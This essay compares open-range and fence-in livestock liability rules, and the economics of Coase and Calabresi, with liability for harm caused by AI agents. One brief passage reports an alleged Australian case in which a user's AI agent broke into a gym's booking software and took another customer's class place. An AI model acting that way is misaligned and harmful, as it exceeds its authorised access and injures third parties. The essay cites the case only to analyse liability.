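# Open-range and fence-in livestock rules as a precedent for liability when AI agents cause harm

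## Who must build the fence: livestock rules and AI agents

Livestock law has two basic rules for who pays when a cow wanders into a neighbour's unfenced cornfield and eats the crop. Under a fence-in rule, the cow's owner pays. Under a fence-out rule, also called open range, the farmer bears the loss, because a farmer can normally recover damages only for animals that get through an adequate fence. English law had the fence-in rule. American colonies and states largely replaced it with the fence-out rule, and many later went back to fence-in, at least in part.

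AI agents are systems that take actions, such as buying things, writing to accounts or running code, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Sometimes they harm people who had nothing to do with them. This raises a question much like the one about the cow, which is whether whoever is behind the agent should pay or the person harmed should have put up better defences. Livestock law may offer guidance, because legislatures tried both answers and historians and economists have studied the results, but it is unclear how much of that experience applies to software.

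### What the two rules do

Open-range and fence-in rules determine who bears the loss when there is no fence, but neither rule by itself requires anyone to build one. *Reforming Outdated Fence Law Provisions* (Centner, 1997) defines fence-in as the rule that makes livestock owners liable when their animals trespass on someone else's property. A rancher under that rule can hire herders or pay for occasional crop damage instead of building a fence, though most will build one because it is usually cheaper.

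A farmer under a fence-out rule can either risk the damage or pay for a lawful fence, and Centner points out that both options can be expensive. A lawful fence meets a standard set by statute. Colorado's standard is three strands of barbed wire on solid posts about twenty feet apart, or something equally good. Suppose the corn is worth $500. Under fence-in, the rancher owes the farmer $500. Under fence-out, the rancher owes nothing if the farmer has no fence, but owes $500 if the cow broke through a lawful one. The farmer can therefore get the protection of the fence-in rule by paying for the wire and posts.

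Some lawmakers imposed a duty to fence in addition to the basic rules about who pays. Kansas requires owners to keep domestic livestock behind a lawful fence, and a Massachusetts order of 1647 required people to fence their cornfields.

England had a fence-in rule, and what may be the earliest reported case, from 1592, treated cattle as animals that their owners had to enclose. By 1662, however, a Massachusetts court had made owners of badly fenced land bear the damage. Many other colonies and states also adopted this fence-out rule, some by statute and some by settlers' custom, and a Colorado court explained in 1880 that the English rule did not suit the condition of the state. Legislators often assumed that fencing animals out of the few places where they were unwelcome cost less than fencing them in. As population grew and livestock mattered less in many areas, many states retreated from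 fence-out, a good number of them in the later 19th century. This shifted the cost of containment from farmers to livestock owners. The retreat was uneven, and Idaho, for instance, still has fence-out as its general rule but allows property owners to petition for a "herd district", where animals may not run at large.

This patchwork is a large part of the history's appeal because it allows the two rules to be compared. In 1879, Alabama counties with fence-in rules had 62 acres of cotton per square mile, against 28 in fence-out counties, according to figures that Centner takes from J. Crawford King. The fence-in rule may have encouraged cotton growing, but counties that already grew more cotton may instead have been more likely to adopt the rule, since cotton growers had the most to gain from it. Crop damage by straying cattle is also a famous example in economics. Ronald Coase used a rancher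 and a farmer as the main illustration in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), and the legal scholar Robert Ellickson later went to Shasta County, California, to find out how neighbours actually handled such disputes.

In Westerns, "open range" means a way of keeping cattle, with herds on unfenced grass and long drives to the railway, that had mostly ended by the 1890s. In law, it means the fence-out rule, which applies however ranchers keep their animals. Even if a rancher in open-range country keeps every cow behind wire, when one gets out and eats a neighboring farmer's corn, the farmer still needs a lawful fence to recover anything.

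Open-range law is still in force long after the cowboy era. Ruyle and Eisenberg (2018) note in *Open Range Law in Arizona* that most Arizonans live outside the state's "no-fence districts" and therefore live under open range. Despite its name, a no-fence district is a fence-in area, because it is the farmer who needs no fence. Courts are still working out the rule's limits. Wallace (2026), in *Texas court clarifies liability for loose cattle on highways*, reports on a Texas appeal over a fatal collision between a vehicle and cattle.

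### Agents and the people around them

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls ordinary language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents "autopilots", which plan and act towards a goal. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. Kolt lists fully automated household purchasing among the consumer uses of agents. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were getting more access to websites, accounts and other real-world systems, and the growing use of agents had made the liability question much more urgent.

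In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, as a broker does. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that an "AI agent" is not an agent in this sense, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). McCullagh calls the phrase a technological label and argues that the system cannot bear responsibility in its own right because it has no legal personality. The same is true of a cow, so compensation for harm caused by either must come from a person or a company.

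It is usually easy to identify who is responsible for a cow, but several parties could be responsible for an AI agent. The developer builds the model, the deployer offers or runs the agent, and the user gives it a task. One company can fill more than one role, as OpenAI did with Operator. Axios adds the cloud provider that hosts the model. A third party is someone who is harmed by an agent and has no contract with its developer, deployer or user.

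Axios describes a small Australian case in which a man left it to his agent to get him into a full gym class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took away another customer's place. The man is the user, and the other customer is a third party. The gym might not be a third party if the man was a paying member, because he would then have a contract with it.

Strict liability means you must pay for harm you caused however careful you were, while negligence means you must pay only if you failed to take reasonable care. The traditional rule for straying cattle is strict liability, so a rancher whose cattle get out must pay even if he checked the gate an hour earlier. Ireland's Law Reform Commission describes the owner as strictly liable for damage when cattle trespass on another person's land. Negligence applies to some other harms involving livestock. In Arizona, Ruyle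 and Eisenberg explain, even an open-range rancher owes ordinary care to motorists on a public highway, though leaving the road unfenced is not by itself negligent.

According to Axios, a core dispute about AI agents is whether companies should be strictly liable for the harm or liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. The second option, negligence, differs from a fence-out rule. In a negligence case, the court asks what the defendant did to prevent the harm. Under a fence-out rule, the court first asks whether the victim had a proper fence. If not, the rancher's carelessness usually doesn't matter, though deliberately driving cattle onto the land is treated differently. Both sides of the dispute Axios describes would hold a careless company liable, while a fence-out rule for AI would excuse that company whenever the victim's defences were too weak.

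A third position is that nobody behind the agent should pay. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reports that many scholars doubt that developers and deployers should be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, because they think opaque and unpredictable models upset ordinary ideas of causation. Herbosch calls this attitude technological exceptionalism. This position would be harsher on victims than open range, under which a farmer could gain a right to damages by building a lawful fence.

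### Matching cattle to software

The proposed correspondence looks like this. Four of the five entries are doubtful.

| Livestock | AI agents | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | The AI agent | Fairly well. Both act without step-by-step direction, and nobody can sue either one. An agent is usually carrying out a task, though, and a stray cow is not. |
| Owner | The developer, the deployer or the user | Doubtful. There are at least three candidates. |
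| Crop | The third party's accounts, data, stock or money | Doubtful. Some of these losses happen outside anything a fence could surround. |
| Fence | Limits on the agent (fence-in) or defences on the third party's site (fence-out) | Doubtful. A shop's website has to let strangers in. |
| Straying | The agent does something its user did not want or the third party does not allow | Doubtful. Often there is no boundary line to cross. |

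The "owner" row causes the most trouble. Fence-in is a simple rule for livestock because everyone can tell who has to pay. "Fence-in for AI agents" could mean at least three different rules, depending on whether the developer, the deployer or the user pays, and each would give a different party the reason to be careful. Axios raises the case of a business that builds an agent on an open model, which anybody can download and modify, and runs it in the cloud. If that agent harms another company, a court can't determine which actor should pay from a rule that charges "the owner".

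The last two rows face an older objection. Around 2000, American courts began treating websites as if they were land on which unwanted software could trespass, and *Place and Cyberspace* (Lemley, 2002) attacked the comparison. Lemley observed that there is no "next door" on the internet. Visitors to a website also don't travel anywhere. Their computers send a request, and the site sends back a page because its owner has set it up to do so, whereas a farmer doesn't choose to feed corn to a neighbour's stray cow. Lemley also noted that it is trivial to be everywhere at once online, while a cow can ruin only one field at a time.

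These objections are good, but they apply to some cases more than others. The Australian booking system had closed the class, and if the agent did hack its way in, "straying through a fence" is a decent description of what happened. The comparison is much weaker when an agent uses a site in the ordinary way and still does damage. Lemley would let courts use the metaphor as long as they took the differences into account, and that seems the right way to treat the table too.

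### The purchasing agent and the small shop

In a hypothetical case, a household uses an AI agent to do its shopping. The agent misreads a feed of current prices, places 400 orders at a small shop, and then cancels them all. The shop loses $12,000, or $30 an order.

Nobody hacked anything or meant any harm. Under a fence-in rule, the shop recovers its $12,000 once a court has decided whether the household, the deployer or the developer counts as the owner. Under a fence-out rule, the shop bears the loss unless it had the digital equivalent of a lawful fence, perhaps an hourly cap on orders per customer. Under negligence, the shop has to show that somebody was careless. The household might have set no spending limit, or the deployer might never have tested how the agent handles a garbled price.

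An order can complicate the case by creating a contract. Lawyers have argued since at least the 1990s about whether computers can make binding contracts. If the shop's terms bound the household to each order, the shop could sue on those terms and would have less need of a fence rule. The case is more useful if we assume the terms did not bind the household, which leaves the shop a third party.

### Who has made this comparison before

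As of December 2026, nobody appears to have worked out the open-range comparison for AI agents. The closest earlier work is Rusch (2000), *Cyberspace and the "Devil's Hatband"*, which reviewed the history of barbed wire in the Old West and argued that "fencing in" and "fencing out" were still useful ideas for the law of cyberspace, and that fences there had definite virtues. It uses the right pair of rules but applies them to the early internet, years before AI agents could shop for people. Lemley cites Rusch, along with *When Animals Attack*, a 2001 law-review note by Steve Fischer about trespass by "spiders", programs that crawl web pages to collect data.

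*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) also draws on the old law of property and animals. Under one doctrine it discusses, the young of a domestic animal belong to the mother's owner, and Fagan considers this as a model for agents that create further agents. When nobody can trace an agent to an owner, Fagan would often let the first party to take control of it keep it. This bears on the "owner" row of the table, but Fagan's main question is who owns the agent and what it produces, which is separate from who should fence or who should pay a neighbour without a fence.

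Other scholars draw on different animals. Seán Boddy and colleagues take medieval English dog law as their model, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), and an article from Harvard University (2026) contrasts the Pomeranian, whose owner you can sue, with the wolf, which has no owner. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting the Animals Act 1971, a British statute, to agents that escape their users' control. All three are about tracing an animal to a keeper or deciding how dangerous it is. None of them addresses whether the victim should have to build a fence before getting compensation. The open-range analogy for AI agents therefore has no established defenders, and no critics who have tested it, so anyone relying on it has to start from the evidence about cattle.

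## Statutes and court decisions on straying cattle

The best-known statement of the English fence-in rule comes from a case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. One of the judges, Colin Blackburn, looked for a principle in older cases about things that escape, most of which involved cattle. Blackburn thought the law on cattle was perfectly clear. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) quotes his statement that the owner "must keep them in at his peril". "At his peril" is an old phrase for strict liability.

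Blackburn then extended the principle well beyond farms, applying it in the Court of Exchequer Chamber's *Rylands v Fletcher* (1866) to "beasts, or water, or filth, or stenches". Two years later the House of Lords, the highest court, approved it in the same case for anything that a person brings onto his land and that is likely to do mischief if it escapes. Lawyers have therefore used cattle law as a precedent for other dangers before, and the resulting rule became a standard part of English law. They borrowed the fence-in rule, though, which has no equivalent of the American lawful fence.

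The strict rule made owners pay for the grass that their cattle ate or trampled, but not for injuries to people unless they knew that the animal was vicious. Blackburn argued that it is not in the general nature of horses to kick or bulls to gore. Ellickson lists further exceptions from modern American law. If cattle stray while someone is driving them along a highway, the owner of the adjoining field has to prove negligence. The cattle owner may also escape liability for damage that nobody could have foreseen, or when an unprecedented windstorm breaches the fence. A victim who left the gate open may recover less, or nothing. Strict liability therefore mostly covered the ordinary damage that cattle do, which people knew from centuries of experience that they do not have with AI agents.

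Responsibility for cattle isn't always obvious either, because ranchers often lease grazing land or pay another rancher to feed their animals. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the possessor of the livestock is strictly liable, but someone who merely owns the land they escaped from is not. Ellickson expected California courts to hold a landlord liable as well if he had negligently helped a tenant's cattle to trespass. The agent for many timberland owners in Shasta County prepared for this with a lease clause that made the rancher cover any such claims. A similar rule for AI would make whoever runs the agent pay first and let the companies involved divide the cost by contract. However, possession is a weaker guide to liability for software, because a developer can shape an agent's behaviour without running it.

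### The American reversal and the partial return

California's legislature replaced the English rule with a fence-out rule in 1850. Some judges denied that the English rule had ever applied in their states. In Illinois, *Seeley v. Peters* (1848) held that the rule had "never been in force". California's judges reached the same conclusion about their own state in *Waters v. Moss* (1859), a case about a horse that failed to jump an open culvert and was killed by a locomotive. The trial court had blamed the owner for letting the horse roam. The appeal court disagreed, because California before the gold discoveries had been "exclusively a grazing country" with its herds on unenclosed land.

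The Colorado Supreme Court described the difference between the two systems in 1880. Under English common law, every piece of land counted as enclosed, "if not by a visible and material fence, by an invisible boundary", so a cow that crossed the boundary was trespassing. Under fence-out rules, only a visible fence counted as an enclosure.

Kansas passed its first fence law in 1855, while it was still a territory. A local history of fencing from Rush County, Kansas, reprints the stricter act of February 1859. Under that act, if an animal broke through a fence of the required height and quality, its owner owed the farmer the true value of the damage. The farmer could keep the animal until the owner had paid for the damage, the animal's feed and the cost of the lawsuit. A year later, the legislature added a specification for smooth-wire fences, which had to be four and a half feet high, with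 three strands of number nine wire, posts sunk two feet deep and no more than nine feet apart, and rollers and levers to keep the wire tight.

The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buford v. Houtz* (1890) overstated the reach of the fence-out rule when it said that the English rule had "nowhere prevailed" during the settlement of the newer parts of the country. Nebraskaland (2024) dates Nebraska's herd law, which made stockmen responsible for restraining their cattle, to 1870, and Dakota Territory and many Kansas counties had herd laws soon afterwards.

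Ellickson reports that an 1892 treatise on railway fences listed 13 states with the English rule and 21 with fence-out rules. The count is incomplete, since the Union had 44 states. From this and an 1874 treatise, Ellickson found that fencing out was the dominant American rule of the period, particularly in the North. Legal textbooks often give the mistaken impression that it was mainly a Western practice.

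Once a state had a fence-out rule, courts were reluctant to undo it. In an 1880 Nebraska Supreme Court opinion, the judge accepted that the state might by then be populous enough to protect owners of wild grazing land in the same way as owners of cropland, but wrote that any such change was up to the legislature.

Legislatures made the change piecemeal. The Kansas laws of 1870 and 1871 let only certain counties adopt a herd law, and the state's Supreme Court struck them down because the constitution required equal treatment of counties. Peters reports in *Herd Laws in Kansas* that Justice David Brewer also worried that if one county had a herd law and the next had a fence law, some people would follow one and some the other, and there might be no fences at all. The legislature responded in 1872 by giving every county the same option. The court accepted this in 1873, even though neighbouring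 counties could still have opposite rules.

The Kansas legislature also neglected to repeal the old fence law. In 1916, a farmer in Gove County, which had a herd law, sued over fields that a neighbour's cattle had ruined. He recovered nothing because the fence law was still in force and he hadn't fenced his crops. Peters treats a statewide herd law of 1929 as the end of the fence law, but according to Rush County, a few counties kept using the older law until the legislature adopted one uniform rule in 1986.

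California reversed its open-range rule in stages. Between 1863 and 1878, the legislature passed 14 fencing statutes for particular counties, most of them protecting farmers who had no fence, and these exceptions began to displace the rule. The Estray Act of 1915 ("estray" is the legal word for a stray animal) restored the English rule for most of the state but left open range in six thinly populated northern counties, including Shasta. The act's text dealt only with a landowner's right to seize strays, but courts held that anyone who could seize a cow without having a fence could also sue for the damage it had done.

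### What counts as a lawful fence

California defined a lawful wire fence as three tightly stretched barbed wires on firmly set posts, with the posts at most one rod (16.5 feet) apart and one wire at least four feet above the ground. Any other fence of equal height, strength and capacity also qualified. Before barbed wire, the state had accepted stone walls of four and a half feet and hedges of five feet. According to *A Landowner's Guide to Fence Law in Texas* (Lashmet, Bradbury and colleagues, 2022), Texas allows posts to stand 30 feet apart if there are stays between them. It has separate measurements for picket, board and rail fences.

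Lawyers call this kind of rule a safe harbour, because anyone who meets the specification knows their legal position. Safe harbours usually protect people from being sued, but this one gives the potential victim a right to sue. A California farmer on open range who has a fence of three good wires doesn't have to prove that the rancher was careless, or that three wires were a sensible choice. Ellickson points out that such a standard is easier to communicate and apply than negligence, which is why some states could let ordinary residents judge fences.

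A landowner can be worse off with a bad fence than with none, because a fence below the standard may count as negligently built. An 1889 California decision let an owner recover for horses hurt by a neighbour's badly stretched barbed wire. Centner cites a Texas statute that likewise makes people with insufficient fences liable. This liability is hard to transfer to software, because a small shop would not expect to owe money to an AI agent's user if its website's defences damaged the agent.

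Legal specifications for fences also become outdated. When Ellickson wrote in 1986, California's had stayed essentially unchanged since the 1910s, although cattlemen in Shasta County customarily put at least four strands of wire in their boundary fences. A four-strand fence easily met the old standard, so anyone who built one was legally protected. But a farmer could also get full legal protection from a fence that local cattlemen would have thought too weak.

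New kinds of fence raise further legal questions. A "virtual fence" uses GPS collars that play a sound when an animal nears a boundary and then give it a mild electric shock. Orngard (2024), in *Virtual Fencing*, found no state or federal law that expressly dealt with the technology. A farmer whose collars contain goats well might still have to build a physical fence if a neighbour insisted. Electric fences have also raised questions, and the Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 256* was a 2017 proposal to clarify that they were legal fences. In June 2026, four senators were proposing that a federal conservation programme cover virtual fences, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts Introduces FENCE Act to Support Nebraska Farmers and Ranchers* (2026).

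All this happened even though the basic fence, wire on posts, has barely changed since the 19th century. A statute that listed the defences a website needs would go out of date much faster. California's "equal height, strength and capacity" clause is probably the part to copy, because it describes what the fence must achieve. Its drawback is that someone must decide whether a given fence achieves it.

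### Rules between fence-in and fence-out

Some laws apply the open-range rule in some circumstances and the fence-in rule in the rest. The Kansas Night Herd Law of 1864 let counties make stock owners responsible for their animals only at night. During the day, a farmer was usually working near the crops and could drive stray cattle off, but nobody was on guard at night. Peters found the records of which counties adopted this rule incomplete, partly because newspapers in the 1860s focused on the Civil War.

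Other rules depended on the species. Even on Shasta County's open range, owners of goats and swine were strictly liable under the English rule. Kansas passed a statewide hog law in 1868, years before it had a general rule for cattle, and let townships opt out. Hogs and goats are presumably harder to keep out with an ordinary fence. Texas voters adopt stock laws, the local form of fence-in rule, separately for different kinds of animal, so the same field can be closed range for horses and open range for cattle. Lashmet and colleagues warn that there is no accurate list of open and closed counties in Texas. Many of the elections took place between 1910 and 1930, and a landowner may have to ask the county clerk to search the records.

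Liability can also depend on an individual animal's history. A Texas owner who knows that a cow is "breachy", meaning prone to break through fences, must keep it in even on open range. The same rule applies to diseased and vicious animals. It seems well suited to AI agents, since a deployer who has already seen an agent break into accounts has much less excuse the second time, although it doesn't help the first victim.

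Intent also matters. A rancher who deliberately drives cattle onto someone else's land is liable on open range, even if the land is unfenced. In *Lazarus v. Phelps* (1894), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that Texas excused owners whose cattle strayed by accident because it did not want to burden them with the heavy expense of fencing vast areas. That excuse did not cover ranchers who used their neighbours' grass on purpose.

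Courts disagreed about how deliberately a rancher had to act to be liable. Ellickson cites Arizona and Colorado cases in which the rancher had to move the cattle across the boundary himself. Other courts held ranchers liable for leaving cattle where they were substantially certain to cross. Colorado's legislature later addressed overstocking by statute. Centner notes that anyone there who stocks land with more animals than it can properly support counts as a trespasser, since the extra animals will have to graze elsewhere. The stricter test, substantial certainty, would cover a company that never tells its agent to ignore a website's limits but gives it a task that it can't complete any other way.

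The law can also give both neighbours duties. Orngard describes "conditional fence-out" laws, found in much of the Midwest, which require livestock owners to fence their animals in and neighbours to help maintain a shared boundary fence.

Even where only the livestock owner has a duty to contain the animals, the owner may be liable only if at fault. In Shasta County's closed range, the owner is strictly liable. Under a Texas stock law, the owner is liable only for having "permitted" the animals to run at large. Courts have held that a temporary escape is not enough, though leaving a gate open or neglecting the fence might be. The uniform Kansas law of 1986 requires proof that the owner was negligent, according to Rush County. People call all of these rules closed range or fence-in, but the Texas and Kansas versions are much closer to negligence than to Blackburn's rule. Proposing "fence-in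 for AI agents" therefore leaves open whether a careful company would be liable.

### Finding the owner and getting paid

If stray cattle eat a farmer's crops, the farmer cannot collect damages without knowing who owns the cattle. Cattle that graze together on open land look much alike, so ranchers branded theirs. *Rise and Fall of the Cowboy* (2019) treats branding as a protection for the rancher's own property and an early form of trademark law. The brand that let a rancher prove he owned a stolen cow also let a farmer prove who owned the cow that ate his corn. Ranchers therefore had their own reason to make their animals traceable, but it is less obvious that users of AI agents do.

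The law also let victims hold straying cattle as security, so they had something of value even if the owner had no money. Under California's Estray Act, a landowner with a right to damages could seize the trespassing cattle, notify the state's Director of Agriculture and, if the conditions were met, have the animals sold to cover the claim. Dakota Territory's herd law of 1871 was similar. Prairie Public (2022) reports that courts could make the owner pay for feeding the captured stock and could authorise its sale. Victims of an AI agent have no comparable security, because a copy of a program would sell for very little.

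The landowner had to take good care of a captured animal and generally could not shoot it. A fruit grower in Mendocino County, California, was convicted of a crime after he shot livestock in his unfenced orchard without warning their owner. Because the county was closed-range, he could have seized the animals and claimed damages instead.

Someone also had to value the loss before trampled grass grew back and destroyed the evidence. Many states gave this job to "fence viewers", local people with no stake in the dispute. Under Washington State's version, three reliable and practical farmers assess the damage within five days of the trespass. In some states, fence viewers also judged whether a fence was good enough or what each neighbour should contribute to it. This was cheap and quick, and it relied on any farmer being able to look at a fence and a field and see what had happened, whereas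 interpreting logs of an AI agent's activity would take rarer skills.

California's 1850 statute also allowed a landowner with a lawful fence to recover double damages when the same defendant offended a second time. The Estray Act dropped this provision, and Ellickson found no reported California decision awarding double damages for cattle trespass. Nevada still had a similar provision for negligent livestock owners when he wrote.

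### Railways

After railways arrived, straying animals were usually the victims, because the railways were landowners running heavy machinery through other people's pastures. Many states responded by requiring the railways to build the fences.

Missouri's 1875 law required railways to fence their lines, with gates at farm crossings and cattle guards to keep animals off the track. Until a railway had done so, it owed double damages for any animal its trains killed because the fences were missing. Once the fences were up, it was liable only if it was negligent or acted wilfully. Illinois gave railways six months from a line's opening to fence it, as *Cairo and St. Louis Railroad Company v. Peoples* records, and then also imposed double damages.

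In August 1877, a train in St. Louis killed a mule worth $135 on an unfenced stretch of line beside cultivated fields. The owner won $270 under the Missouri law. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Missouri Pacific Railway Co. v. Humes* (1885), the company argued that the extra $135 took its property without due process of law and denied it equal protection. The Court upheld the award, holding that a legislature could punish a railway for neglecting its fences and could let the injured owner, rather than the state, keep the money.

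In Kansas, railways had to fence their lines beside pastures and herd laws required ranchers to control their cattle, so the courts had to decide what happened when one or both sides broke the law. An 1878 decision held that if neither side had complied, a rancher whose animal died on the track got nothing. Two decisions in 1884 added that a rancher who had obeyed the herd law could recover from a railway that had not fenced. In effect, ranchers had to obey the herd law to have a claim, much as farmers had to have a lawful fence.

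These railway fencing laws are the closest in the record to a safety rule for machines. They required a specific safeguard, a fence, and put the duty on a company that had money. The company owed double damages until it built the fence and faced a lighter standard of liability afterward. A legislature could write something similar for deployers of AI agents. The main difficulty is that a railway could fence its own track, where all the collisions happened, while an agent does much of its damage on other people's systems. The safeguard would therefore have to be a limit on the agent itself, which is harder to inspect because it isn't physically visible like a fence.

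### Highways

The harshest results involved motor traffic. On the night of 8 May 1994, three vehicles in turn hit the same black Angus cow, owned by Two Dot Ranch, on an unfenced Wyoming highway. Two people in the third vehicle died. About 37 of the ranch's cattle had apparently got out through a gate with a broken lock, into a pasture that the federal Bureau of Land Management had closed to grazing. An official had told the ranch about the cattle four days before the crashes.

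Those four days made no difference in *Andersen v. Two Dot Ranch, Inc.* (2002), though they would be central under ordinary negligence law. Signs marked the area as open range, and the Wyoming Supreme Court held that a rancher's duty of care to drivers does not include keeping livestock off an unfenced road in such an area. Since the ranch had no duty to keep the cattle out, it owed drivers no duty to bring the cattle back. Whether the cattle were allowed in that pasture was a matter between the ranch and the Bureau.

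The victims did not lose every claim. The people in the first car had settled, and the court let a jury hear the case against the second driver because she had allegedly sent her young son into the road to warn traffic. The ranch, which owned the cow, paid nothing. Unlike a farmer, a motorist cannot put up a lawful fence and can only slow down, stay at home or buy insurance. Many third parties harmed by AI agents would be in the motorist's position.

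The judges reasoned that drivers who have seen the signs can choose their speed and time of travel, that a broader duty would require hundreds of miles of expensive fencing, and that motorists could readily buy insurance. They noted that the legislature had revised the livestock laws repeatedly since 1869 without imposing such a duty. They also noted that English common law, though strict about crop damage, had never required owners to keep animals off the highway. The claim would therefore have failed under the English rule too.

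State courts disagree about whether owners must keep livestock off roads in open-range areas. The Texas Supreme Court refused in 1999 to create a duty to keep a horse off a farm road in an area without a stock law. Decisions in Arizona, California and New Mexico suggest that ranchers may have to keep animals off public roads even on open range, and in 2000 Montana's highest court abandoned years of precedent that had protected ranchers. Texas treats land along state and U.S. highways as closed range, but owners there are liable only for "knowingly" permitting an animal to roam. In *Pruski v. Garcia* (2020), a driver who had hit a bull on a state highway argued unsuccessfully that the county's stock law should apply instead, since its "permit" standard is easier to prove. Lashmet and colleagues call the decision favourable to livestock owners across the state.

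The Wyoming judges also noted that only 37 of the state's 4,071 vehicle accidents with injuries in 1999 involved a cow, and they concluded that the danger was not extraordinary. The figure doesn't separate open range from fenced roads, and the judges had no comparison with a state where ranchers must fence, so it doesn't show whether the open-range rule causes deaths. Statutes and judgments show that legislatures could write all these rules and that courts could apply them, mostly without much difficulty. To find out how the rules affected fences, farms and accidents, someone has to compare counts of each under the two rules.

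## Economic theory of who should bear the cost

In the best-known economic argument about straying cattle, a rancher and a farmer who can bargain freely end up with the same cattle, crops and fences under fence-in as under fence-out, and the law decides only which of them pays. Real bargaining is rarely free, and when it is difficult, the rule also affects what they raise, grow and fence. Economists have several ideas about how to choose the rule.

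### Coase's rancher and farmer

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that harm between neighbours is reciprocal. When cattle eat a farmer's corn, the damage requires both the cattle and the crop. Keeping the cattle out saves corn but means the rancher produces less meat, so the value of the corn has to be compared with the value of the meat. Earlier economists, following the British economist Arthur Pigou, treated the harm as something one neighbour did to the other, and would have made the rancher pay damages or a tax.

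In Coase's example, one steer destroys one ton of crops a year, two destroy three tons, three destroy six and four destroy ten. Crops sell for $1 a ton, and fencing the farmer's land costs $9 a year. Suppose also that a third steer would earn the rancher $2.50 a year before counting crop damage.

Under a fence-in rule, the rancher doesn't keep the third steer, because it earns him $2.50 and adds $3 to the damages he owes. Under a fence-out rule with no fence, he owes nothing. But the farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of the steer, and the rancher would accept anything above $2.50, so they can agree on $2.75 and the rancher gives up the steer. Coase's point is that turning down $3 to keep the steer costs the rancher as much as paying $3 in damages. If the steer earned $4, the rancher would keep it under both rules, because $4 is more than the damages or the most the farmer would offer.

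The same reasoning applies to the fence. A herd of four would destroy $10 of crops, so a $9 fence is worth building unless keeping a smaller herd would cost less. The rancher pays for the fence under a fence-in rule, and the farmer pays under a fence-out rule.

Bargaining can also change whether the farmer plants. Coase imagines a field that yields $12 of crops and costs $10 to farm, with cattle that destroy $3 of the crop. Under fence-in alone, the rancher reimburses the $3, so the farmer still makes $2 and has no reason to stop planting. Leaving the field empty would be better overall, because it would avoid $3 of damage and give up only $2 of profit. The rancher can therefore pay the farmer $2.50 not to plant, which leaves each of them 50 cents better off.

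The economist George Stigler later named the general result the Coase theorem. It says that when rights are clear and bargaining is free, resources are used the same way no matter who holds the rights. About twenty economists had argued with Coase about it over dinner in Chicago. Stigler recalled that they first voted twenty to one against Coase and later voted unanimously for him, but Galiani's *AI at Your Side* notes that, according to the historian Steven Medema, nobody actually voted.

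The theorem needs a qualification even if bargaining is free, because a legal right makes its holder richer, and richer people may be willing to pay more for what they want (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*). Someone who has to buy silence from a noisy neighbour may therefore settle for less of it than someone who already has a right to it. Both outcomes are efficient, meaning that nobody could gain from a further deal without someone else losing. This effect matters less between two businesses that only want the largest profit.

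### When bargaining is costly

Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side is keeping to it. These steps create transaction costs, and people won't make a deal if those costs exceed what they would gain from it.

Galiani uses another rancher example to show how the liability rule can change the size of the herd when bargaining is costly. Steers sell for $300 each. The first costs $100 to raise, and each additional steer costs $50 more, up to $300 for the fifth. Each steer also destroys $100 of the neighbour's crops. A rancher who ignores the damage keeps five, but with crop damage included, the fourth and fifth together cost $150 more than they sell for. Under fence-in, the rancher has to pay for the damage, so he keeps three. Under fence-out, the farmer could pay him to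 keep fewer, but if reaching a deal costs $200 and saves only $150, they won't make one, and the herd stays at five.

This example favours fence-in because the farmer has no cheap way to avoid the damage. In Coase's example of the $12 field, the farmer should change his behaviour instead. If bargaining were too expensive, he would keep growing corn under fence-in, and the cattle would eat it. Economists have since tested Coase's prediction on county records, and Ellickson tested it by interviewing ranchers. Even without those tests, the two examples suggest how to choose a rule when deals are unlikely.

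Under the least-cost avoider principle, the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge, developed the principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), where he called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman called Calabresi's book the most important on tort theory in fifty years.

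The least-cost avoider is not always the party most people would blame. In an example that Galiani takes from Coase, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. The factory could stop the smoke with a $90 device, while the neighbours could avoid the harm for $40. If the factory faces a $100 tax on its smoke, it buys the device, and society spends $50 more than necessary. American legislators made a similar rough judgement when they assumed that fencing cattle out of a few fields was cheaper than fencing them in.

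Often nobody knows who the least-cost avoider is. Calabresi and Melamed would then put the cost on the party that, if this choice proves wrong, can most easily pay the other side to prevent the harm. For AI agents, that is probably the deployer. It can make a standard offer to thousands of shops, but the shops would struggle to make it a joint offer, since each would prefer to let the others pay.

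Coase also discussed ways to avoid bargaining. One business can own both the ranch and the farm, so that a manager settles conflicts between them. The government can require or forbid particular actions. Or people can live with the harm, which is the best choice if every remedy costs more than it saves.

### How much care and how many animals

A rancher can reduce crop damage by looking after each animal better, which raises his level of care, or by keeping fewer animals, which lowers his activity level. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explained why this distinction matters for the choice of rule. Both strict liability and negligence can give the rancher a reason to be careful, but negligence gives him little reason to limit the size of his herd.

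If a fence in Galiani's steer example were so expensive that no court would call the rancher careless for not having one, he would owe nothing under negligence. He would therefore ignore the crop damage and keep five steers. Under strict liability, he would pay $100 for the damage each steer does, so he would keep three.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) expresses the point in a formula. Let z be the number of times someone does a risky thing, b(z) the benefit from it, x the spending on care each time, p(x) the chance of an accident with that much care, and h the harm from an accident. Society's net gain is b(z) − z(x + p(x)h). Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so his net gain equals society's. Under negligence, he spends the required amount on care, c, and his net gain is b(z) − zc. He does not pay for the harm that happens despite his care,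 zp(c)h, so he does the risky thing too often.

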